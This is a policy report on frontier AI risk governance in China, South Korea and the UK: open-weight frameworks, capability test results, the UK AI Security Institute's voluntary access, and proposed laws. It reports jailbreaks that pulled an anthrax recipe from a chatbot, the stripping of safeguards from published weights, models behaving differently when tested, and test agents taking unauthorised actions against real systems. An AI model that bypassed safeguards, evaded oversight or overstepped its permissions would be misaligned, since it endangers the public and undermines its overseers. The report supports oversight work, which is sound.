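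*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) adapts the scheme to models whose weights anyone can download. Concordia AI wrote this version with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

| Zone | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights, if altered copies would also be acceptable |
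| Yellow | Check who the users are, filter questions and answers, oversee deployment | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release |

The last column matters a great deal in China, where many developers publish their weights. Tse and colleagues argue that the line should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Once the weights are public, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for people without that skill to download.

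Testers should therefore measure the most dangerous version of a model that somebody could make from its weights. They would retrain the model to bring out its harmful abilities and then test the result. This is much more demanding than China's filing assessment, which puts questions to the unmodified model.

Developers have no formula for deciding when a model has crossed a risk threshold. They weigh where the model will run, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. The last factor is hard to apply to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a model with published weights has no single receiving society. A developer who took this factor seriously would have to base the threshold on the least prepared country.

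Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a new model with what people can already get. If the model only repeats what cheap existing tools offer, it adds little risk, and a lighter evaluation is enough. This is fair for one release, but every developer can point to the previous developer's model, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as Tse and colleagues accept. They ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. This is sensible, but no individual company has much reason to do it.

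The preventive measure they emphasize most is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which TC260 has recommended since 2024. In recent studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Removing knowledge after training is much less effective. In one case, researchers restored the knowledge by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

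### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Lab published the first set of results in July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas, including cyber offence and biological and chemical risks. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed study of the threats before saying more.

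Several American developers similarly concluded in 2025 that they could not rule out dangerous capability in their models, and switched on extra safeguards. A developer can do this for a model it hosts, but once the weights are public, it can do little except be more careful with the next model.

The newest edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from February 2026, reports tests of 13 models. Eight are from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and five are American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None is from DeepSeek. This edition updates the cyber tests but not the biological and chemical ones, so the weapons findings still date from July 2025.

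| Area | What the model had to do | Finding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Find errors in laboratory protocols; answer questions about hazardous biology | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | July 2025 |
| Chemistry | Answer questions about hazardous chemistry | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | July 2025 |
| Separate hacking skills | Break into a server and find a hidden piece of text | Solved easy and medium tasks; consistently failed those needing long planning or complex reverse engineering | February 2026 |

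The biology and chemistry tests also recorded whether a model refused improper requests. That result matters much less for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals. The tests also do not directly measure uplift, which is how much further a person would get with the model's help. Finding the mistake in a protocol shows only that a model could help someone.

Liu and colleagues separate two dangers in cyber offence: a model can make a human attacker more capable, or it can carry out an attack alone. They estimate the first with the hidden-text puzzles. To test the second, they expanded their set of practice networks to 32, adding 17 more complex scenarios. The model must analyse a weakness and then produce a working attack.

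Models that solved a puzzle usually did so on the first try. When something went wrong, the models were poor at finding the error or changing their approach. That would be a serious handicap in a real network, where an attacker's first attempt often fails.

However, this finding is poor evidence about models released in summer 2026. Liu and colleagues closed their list of models on 31 January 2026, when Zhipu's entry was GLM-4.7. By July, RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) was describing the same company's GLM 5.2 as almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. But RANE is a risk consultancy, and its note is not a test report.

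Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform, which is better suited to this pace. The first edition, described in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracked cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers. Concordia AI set it up partly because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and no independent party verifies them.

The platform's results changed sharply within a few months. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, the headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true if capabilities grew faster than safeguards. But Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, and a change in method could explain some of the rise.

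### What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body, published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Eighteen companies later disclosed how they were carrying them out, according to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (March 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The disclosures covered 43 practices, such as organising safety teams, attacking their own models to find faults and responding to emergencies.

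The commitments cover risk management, transparency, frontier safety research, and the security of models, data and infrastructure. A company could report real work in each area without having tested its models for chemical weapons capability.

A revised text, released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, added commitments to prevent frontier AI risks and increase international cooperation. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute and the alliance's secretariat, would work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify what they do. This testing could provide evidence of whether signatories keep their commitments, if CAICT tests for the right things and publishes what it finds.

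The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among national AI safety institutes, hosted that session. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe its creation as a pivotal moment for the country's frontier AI governance, but see substantial domestic obstacles ahead. The association is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT. Developers cannot tell from this arrangement which Chinese body must approve a dangerous model.

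State-linked testing in China has been uneven. CAICT's safety benchmark once covered topics such as power-seeking by models, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that later that year a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models for cyber misuse and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards. It also notes that China's white paper on arms control warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address other weapons risks or cyber misuse.

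Outside reviewers have found Chinese developers less forthcoming than Western ones. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, compared eight companies in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It listed a safety policy for each of the five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. A month later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Z.AI with sharing more about how it assesses risk. The index's reviewers complained that even the companies that disclosed most left out key risks, and that outside reviews were far from independent.

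In August 2026 Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This staged release was more useful than publishing a policy, and the order was right because a developer can still act on bad results while it holds the only copy.

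The account comes from Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.AI staff, so it is hardly neutral. The example is also much weaker than a rule, because Z.AI chose its own partners and decided when the evaluations were good enough. A competitor that skipped all these steps would have broken no filing requirement. Even so, the practice may be spreading. In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot's model Kimi had curbs on cyber offence.

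### Chinese scholars on terrorists and criminals

The essays in the Tsinghua collection are about non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and criminal gangs. The six authors agree that the danger is real, but they disagree about where it comes from and therefore about what a government should control.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, focuses mainly on the model. She considers weapons risks less likely than disinformation and cyberattack but extremely severe, and she thinks the danger comes from a model's ability to combine scattered information for someone without training. She would let developers publish general reasoning and programming abilities openly, but restrict the release of any model shown to have CBRN capability. In her view, developers should test how a non-expert might misuse a model, and bring in outside specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity, before publishing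 its weights.

Xiao's proposed rule comes close to being capability-based and goes well beyond what the filing standard requires. However, the weapons tests she relies on are all American. One is OpenAI's work on GPT-4. In another, from the RAND Corporation, three American models gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. To apply her rule, a Chinese official would need comparable evidence about Chinese models, and the newest biology findings from Shanghai are more than a year old.

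Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks that a focus on capability misses part of the problem. In his view, an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only when laboratories are poorly supervised, people can obtain materials across borders and practical know-how circulates online. He wants governments to look at "context risk" as well as capability. He has a point, since a design is of little use to someone who can't get the materials. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can't change these conditions.

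Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, writes that terrorists' use of language models is still scattered and experimental and has not fundamentally changed terrorism. His strongest examples involve propaganda, such as a video with an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Even so, he wants governments to require their open-source companies to keep supervising the models they release. It is hard to see how a company could do this once other people are running the weights on their own machines.

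In an essay meant to show how China already reduces the risk from terrorists and criminals, Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, says that companies should set safety red lines and limit the deployment of high-risk models. But none of his examples of company practice is a test for weapons knowledge. Weibo screens for tutorials on illicit AI products, Douyin trains its model to recognise false information, and Xiaohongshu improves answers on medicine, finance and minors.

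### The London statement

Some senior Chinese scientists want testing to be compulsory. Chinese and Western researchers met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, took part with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute published the text from the meeting as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

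The signatories expect non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They think some damage is already likely because preparation has lagged. They think biological misuse is following more slowly, although in two years leading models have gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems.

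For cyberattack, they ask governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. They want this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay can be temporary. It gives defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities the model could exploit, which matters most for models with open weights.

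For biology, they propose graded oversight, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The authorities would get early access to models that might substantially help with a biological weapon, so that developers would not make the decision alone. Neither China's filing procedure nor South Korea's Article 32 provides for this kind of graded oversight or early access.

The proposal does not say where to put the threshold, which is the hardest question. Testers disagree about how well a puzzle or a written protocol predicts real harm, and a legal threshold would turn that disagreement into a dispute between companies and the state. The signatories also were not speaking for their governments. But they were right that each leading AI country needs its own capacity to test. The World Internet Conference report, which assessed 24 countries up to August 2026, found that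 most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

Unlike AISI and China's network, South Korea's institute has a basis in statute. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act allows the Minister of Science and ICT to operate an AI safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and supporting the work on Article 32. The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Act passed, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. It planned for about 30 staff.

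Article 12 assigns the institute tasks but gives it no power over developers. The institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, give testers access to its servers or delay a release until testing is finished. The ministry can inspect companies and could presumably ask the institute's staff to help assess what it finds, but it has reserved investigations for exceptional cases during the grace period. In practice, the institute tests the models that developers agree to share or that anyone can use.

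In 2025 it joined institutes from several other countries, including AISI, in an exercise on testing AI agents. One part dealt with cybersecurity and another with leaks of sensitive information and fraud. The main purpose was to compare testing methods, since two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently. The exercise was useful groundwork, but the ministry could not use it to determine whether a particular chatbot could help a novice make a nerve agent.

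The institute could contribute most through Article 32, by telling ministry officials what a developer's report left out. With about 30 people, it could do that for a few models a year, but it could hardly repeat the developers' tests for all of them.

### Seoul's response to Claude Mythos

In 2026 the South Korean government had to consider offensive cyber capability because of a foreign model, Claude Mythos. The model was good enough at finding software vulnerabilities to worry network operators and interest defenders. AISI measured the extent of this ability. Seoul's problem was that it controlled neither the model nor the company that developed it.

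On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable, according to RANE. South Korean officials now also worried that the country's defenders would lose access to the best American models. The government planned a domestic AI model for security work so that its defenders would not depend on US decisions.

The concern about access was reasonable. If a bank in Seoul cannot use the best tool for finding flaws in its software, an attacker with a comparable tool may find those flaws first. The restriction on foreigners does not stop an attacker who is in the United States or who uses a Chinese open-weight model that is nearly as good.

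The AI Basic Act's safety duties played no visible part in this response, and they probably could not have done much. Article 32 might have required Anthropic to send the ministry a risk assessment if Mythos met all three conditions, but the ministry has not publicly said that the article covers any model. The Act's strongest power is an order to suspend a service, but that would take a model away from South Korean users, which is what the government feared. No article obliges a foreign developer to keep offering a model or to let Korean experts test it.

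The other half of the Act, which promotes the AI industry, fits the plan for a domestic model better because it gives the government a general basis for supporting AI development. However, a ministry can fund a security model without relying on it.

A successful Korean model would raise the same question as Mythos, because finding flaws for defenders takes much of the skill that an attacker wants. Yet security testing is not on the high-impact list, and a specialised model could easily stay below 10^26 FLOP. If the state used the model only for defence or national security, Article 4 would exclude it from the Act. The government could still have the Korean AI Safety Institute test the model before anyone uses it, and could make this a condition of its funding.

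## How the UK institute gets access to models, and what it cannot order

The UK has no statute on AI models. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors, so the medicines regulator looks at software that helps diagnose patients, and the financial regulator looks at software that assesses loans. The UK therefore regulates AI by how it is used, but has no written list of uses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises this approach as adaptable, but warns that many of these regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise.

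Even with more money, no sector regulator would be responsible for checking whether a general chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent. AISI looks for such abilities, but it has no legal powers and can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### A research body inside government

The government founded AISI in November 2023. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began that April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In February 2025, "Safety" in its name became "Security", and the institute narrowed its focus. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Cyber misuse comes first on its list, followed by "dual-use science", which includes chemistry and biology.

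The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Star, puts the funding at £360 million, which must cover several years. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

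AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. That is generous for the British civil service, but many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

AISI is part of the government and answers to ministers, whichever department it now belongs to. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still listed it there at the end of November 2026. The government has since reorganised its departments, and the AI minister now speaks for the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

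### One test from start to finish

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. In its posts up to October 2026, AISI announced no such agreement with a Chinese developer.

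In its first year, AISI concentrated its testing on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it would miss a small program that designs toxic molecules. AISI has since also studied some specialised biological models.

The developer gives the testers a version of the model, usually before it is final. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, for example, they tested a pre-release snapshot. The testers also need access that customers don't get. In cyber tests in July 2026, they switched off the developers' classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. With the filters on, the testers might not be able to tell whether a request failed because a filter blocked it or because the model lacked the skill.

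It is less clear how much AISI learns about how developers build their models. AISI says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps developers describe their approach in general terms but don't share their training data or exact training methods. If so, AISI would struggle to check whether a developer had left weapons material out of the data.

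One of the two parts of the testing measures what the model can do without its safeguards. For cyberattack, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests by spring 2025, which it can run quickly on a new model. These tests often fail to show the most a model can do, so specialists in cybersecurity and AI also work with the model directly, as a skilled attacker would.

The other part measures how well the safeguards hold. In May 2026, New York Times reporters watched four AISI staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but the team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a recipe.

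AISI reports its findings privately to the developer. It also shares research with other parts of the British government, the US government and national security agencies. A state body has an advantage over a private testing firm because it can use secret intelligence about what attackers want when it judges how much a capability matters.

The developer then decides what to do. It can retrain the model, strengthen a filter, limit who gets access, postpone the release or do nothing.

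AISI publishes some of the results, occasionally very quickly. Its findings on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos came out six days after the company announced the model. It doesn't publish its full methods, though. In early 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) explained that this was to stop people from manipulating the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. AISI's research agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science. That secrecy is reasonable, because a list of prompts that produced a weapons recipe would help someone trying to make a weapon. But it also means the public can't check whether a developer acted on a warning about weapons.

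### When AISI finds a problem

Developers change their safeguards after these tests. In spring 2026, AISI's testers got past the protections on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government also credited AISI with helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems were widely used.

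These accounts come from AISI and the government, which both have reasons to present the work as effective. They are also about safeguards, which are relatively easy to improve. None of them describes a developer cancelling or delaying a release because of something AISI found. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's cyber skills. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also decided to delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety.

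Suppose AISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but the developer thought its existing filters were good enough. AISI could argue with the company, warn ministers or publish a statement, but it could not delay the release or fine the developer. It also could not have forced the developer to hand over the model in the first place.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the new department, examined these limits in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The last gap is the most serious, because a test is most valuable when it reveals something the developer had not accepted.

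Publicity is the closest thing AISI has to a penalty. It would probably work quite well for cyberattack, where AISI publishes a good deal and network operators pay attention. It is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because AISI could hardly publish its best evidence.

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that early factory laws achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833 to enforce them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). AISI is in the opposite position, with inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

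### The model AISI could not test

In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, releasing it only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test their newest models before AISI did. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

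In October the White House reversed its request after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described this as AISI resuming its tests of frontier models. That probably overstates the interruption, since AISI had tested Astra and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is also unclear how much access AISI regained. Narayan did not name every model it was evaluating, so Mythos 5.1 may or may not have been among them.

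The minister was frank about the weakness of his position. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's access therefore depends on the goodwill of both the US government and the developers.

A British testing law might not have helped. The most obvious version would require a test before a developer offers a model in the UK, so it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. A law that required testing of every model, wherever it was sold, would conflict with American instructions, and an American company would almost certainly follow the American ones.

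### Should access stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it started quickly. By February 2024, about three months after its founding, AISI was testing models before their release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, by comparison, took more than a year to come into force.

Leading developers have also cooperated. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Some companies let AISI test much more than the finished product. That same month, AISI described attacking the internal systems that developers use to monitor their own models. Companies might be less open if AISI could fine them for what it found.

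Voluntary work is also easy to adapt. When models began to behave differently during tests, AISI could study this without waiting for Parliament to redefine a capability. It can change its methods from one model to the next, whereas a legal standard might keep a poor test in place for years. China's filing standard, with its 90% pass mark, illustrates this risk.

AISI can also influence policy without legal powers. On 30 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee that day. AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times.

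The argument against voluntary access is that it works worst with the developers a government most needs to reach. A careful company submits its model and takes the results seriously, but a careless one can decline, and a company that expects bad results has a good reason to. AISI may also hesitate to criticise a developer publicly if it needs access to that developer's next model, although there is no direct evidence that it has held back for this reason.

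Another weakness involves open-weight models. AISI can test them after release without permission, since anyone can download the weights, and it has tested several Chinese models. But testing at that stage can only help defenders know what to expect.

A statute could compel companies with a substantial business in Britain, including Google DeepMind, but it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts model weights on an American website. The Commons committee noted that companies based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

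On balance, the voluntary arrangement worked well for building expertise but is poorly suited to handling disagreements with companies. A legal duty to submit models, with a power to delay release in rare cases, need not end the cooperative work that makes up most of AISI's testing. Companies might share somewhat less, but the government would no longer have to rely on persuasion when a company was wrong about its own model.

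### The promised bill

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute, citing press reports, described a bill that would make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments, such as those from Seoul, legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. As described, the bill would have given legal force to a company's promise not to release a model with intolerable risks, but it would not have given AISI the power to demand a model.

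The bill never appeared, and press accounts differed on whether it had been dropped. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) used the headline "AI bill scrapped", but the article called the bill only very unlikely. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had "all but" confirmed this.

The government's own statements since then are clearer:

| Date (2026) | Statement | Position on a frontier AI law |
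|---|---|---|
| 13 May | King's Speech, which sets out the bills for the session | 37 bills, but no plan for further AI regulation |
| 8 July | Narayan's evidence to Parliament | Legislation could eventually be part of the approach |
| 7 September | Government update on AI | No frontier AI bill listed |
| 12 October | Narayan's speech | "We will legislate wherever necessary" |
| 1 December | Downing Street statement on AI | A cybersecurity bill, but no frontier AI bill |

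The May entry comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The King's Speech included a bill that would let businesses test new AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, nearly the opposite of what campaigners wanted.

In August, eWEEK reported that Narayan still would not rule out compulsory testing before release. A week after the September update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", without committing the government to anything specific.

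As of December 2026, the government had no frontier AI bill before Parliament and had announced no date for one, though it had not ruled one out. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). For now he is relying on requests, and in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

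The government put another £500 million in the Budget towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

The one relevant bill before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This should make Britain harder to attack, but the bill does not restrict AI models that can carry out attacks, and it does not cover chemical weapons.

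Narayan promised in October to amend the bill so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the result will depend on which organisations the law covers and how it defines an incident. As with the draft South Korean Notice, a dangerous ability that has only shown up in testing may not count.

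### Best practice in place of rules

A few hours after Narayan's speech on 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the problems it thinks most pressing and the technical practices it thinks developers need to deal with them. Burnham had told the UN in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and the paper was an early step. AISI hopes that the agreed practices will later feed into formal standards.

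The most important change is in timing. AISI argues that models have advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage their risks, and that some risks now appear during development, before any release. This limits AISI's main method, testing shortly before launch, which comes too late if a developer's staff have been using a dangerous model for months or if an agent breaks out of a training exercise. AISI has experienced the second problem itself. In July, agents in its cyber tests took unauthorised actions against real people and systems.

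AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and a developer that ignored the paper would face no penalty. The same is true of China's Safety Governance Framework, but TC260 can turn its guidance into standards that officials use to judge filings. No such procedure exists for British best practice, so it would have little effect on an unwilling company without a new law or pressure from customers and insurers.

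The paper could still help Parliament. A law requiring "adequate" testing would mean little unless someone had worked out what adequate testing involves, and AISI is better placed to do that than most legislators.

### What a British law might contain

The Commons committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It recommends a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

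Separating AISI from the regulator is a good idea. AISI could keep working with developers as a technical partner, and companies would know that a different organisation decides on penalties. Some awkwardness would remain, because companies would also know that the regulator relies on AISI's findings.

The committee's proposal would cover the nerve agent chatbot that sector regulators miss, provided ministers set a threshold for weapons capability. It would also apply during development. But the MPs left much of the hard work to the government, including setting the thresholds. Governments normally have two months to reply to such a report, so a reply would be due in January 2027.

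eWEEK pointed out that any law on compulsory testing would also have to specify whether the test covers only the model or also an agent with tools and passwords. If it covered only the model, a developer could pass the test and add the tools afterwards.

The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a much harsher law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of AI able to overpower or evade the British government, armed forces and police. The bill treats certain abilities, including breaking into computer networks and developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as "precursor skills" that bring a system closer to that point. No current British rule is based on AI capabilities in this way.

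A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with little meaningful human direction. A novice who only follows the model's instructions would not count as directing it, so a chatbot that led him through every step of making a nerve agent would be covered. A model that helped a trained chemist solve one difficult problem would probably not be covered, even though that help could be just as dangerous.

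Under the draft, the government would have to require precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data. Deliberately improving one would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for individuals. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions would be no defence. A British security firm could therefore be committing an offence if it trained a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find the weak points.

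## What the UK institute has measured in chemistry, biology and cyber

A British testing law would need a way to measure how dangerous a model is when its provider has declared no dangerous use. AISI has worked on this since 2023. Its testers ignore the product description and give the model a task that someone building a weapon or breaking into a computer system would need done, or a harmless substitute for one. A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so they compare it with specialists' scores on the same questions, novices' performance without the model, or the time a skilled person would need.

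The broadest public account of these measurements is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The report does not name the models or companies, so outsiders cannot use it to judge a particular chatbot. AISI's later posts on cyberattack do name them.

### Questions that specialists find hard

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover the design of experiments, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with a relevant PhD or equivalent professional experience answered them to provide a baseline, and scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

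Models first outscored the biology specialists at the start of 2024. By late 2025 the best model score was up to 60% higher than the specialists' score of about 38%, which put it at about 61%. The report gives most of its results as relative differences like this, so the table below converts them to absolute scores.

| Test | Design | Specialists' score | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
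| Biology questions | More than 280 questions | 38% | About 61% |
| Biology troubleshooting | Questions about experiments that have gone wrong | 44% | About 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Three tasks, 20 attempts at each | 42%, 48% and 64% | First passed the specialists in mid-2025 |

Part of the models' lead probably comes from breadth of knowledge. A biologist knows one area of the subject very well, so a model with fair knowledge of every area can beat her overall score without matching her in her own. That breadth still matters for uplift, because a novice doesn't know which specialist to ask.

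The troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the help a novice would need. The photographs show ordinary laboratory problems that a beginner may be unable to describe in words, such as contamination or an instrument reading they can't interpret.

AISI also asks models to write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other AI models mark each one out of 10, and a mark below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. An AI marker might give a high mark to a protocol that reads well but makes no sense, so AISI tested selected protocols in a real laboratory to check the marks. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

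They did worse when they had to complete a design on their own. In one test, agents with web search and biology software had to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. The agents could find the right sequences in public databases even from vague instructions, but they failed to put together a complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

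### Novices with and without a model

AISI's most direct measure of uplift is its study of non-experts writing protocols for recreating a virus. AISI found that the odds of success were 4.7 times higher for people who had a model than for those who had only the internet. Press coverage described people with a model as almost five times as likely to succeed, which overstates the effect unless success is rare. For example, if 15 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 45 in 100 succeeded with a model. If they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed, the figure would be about 70 in 100.

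The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need at least about 260 protocols to produce an interval that narrow, which is considerably more evidence than the small early studies of uplift had.

A feasible protocol still has to be carried out in a laboratory. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This suggests that the model helped, but the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder at the tasks. None of these studies had a novice make a weapon, so they don't test later steps such as scaling up a procedure.

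AISI acknowledges that performance on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world. It also warns that its tests may underestimate what a model can do, because testers often can't retrain the model or give it as much computing time as a determined user might. The tests mostly measure a model's ability rather than what its safeguards let the public get out of it, but those safeguards failed in every system AISI had tested.

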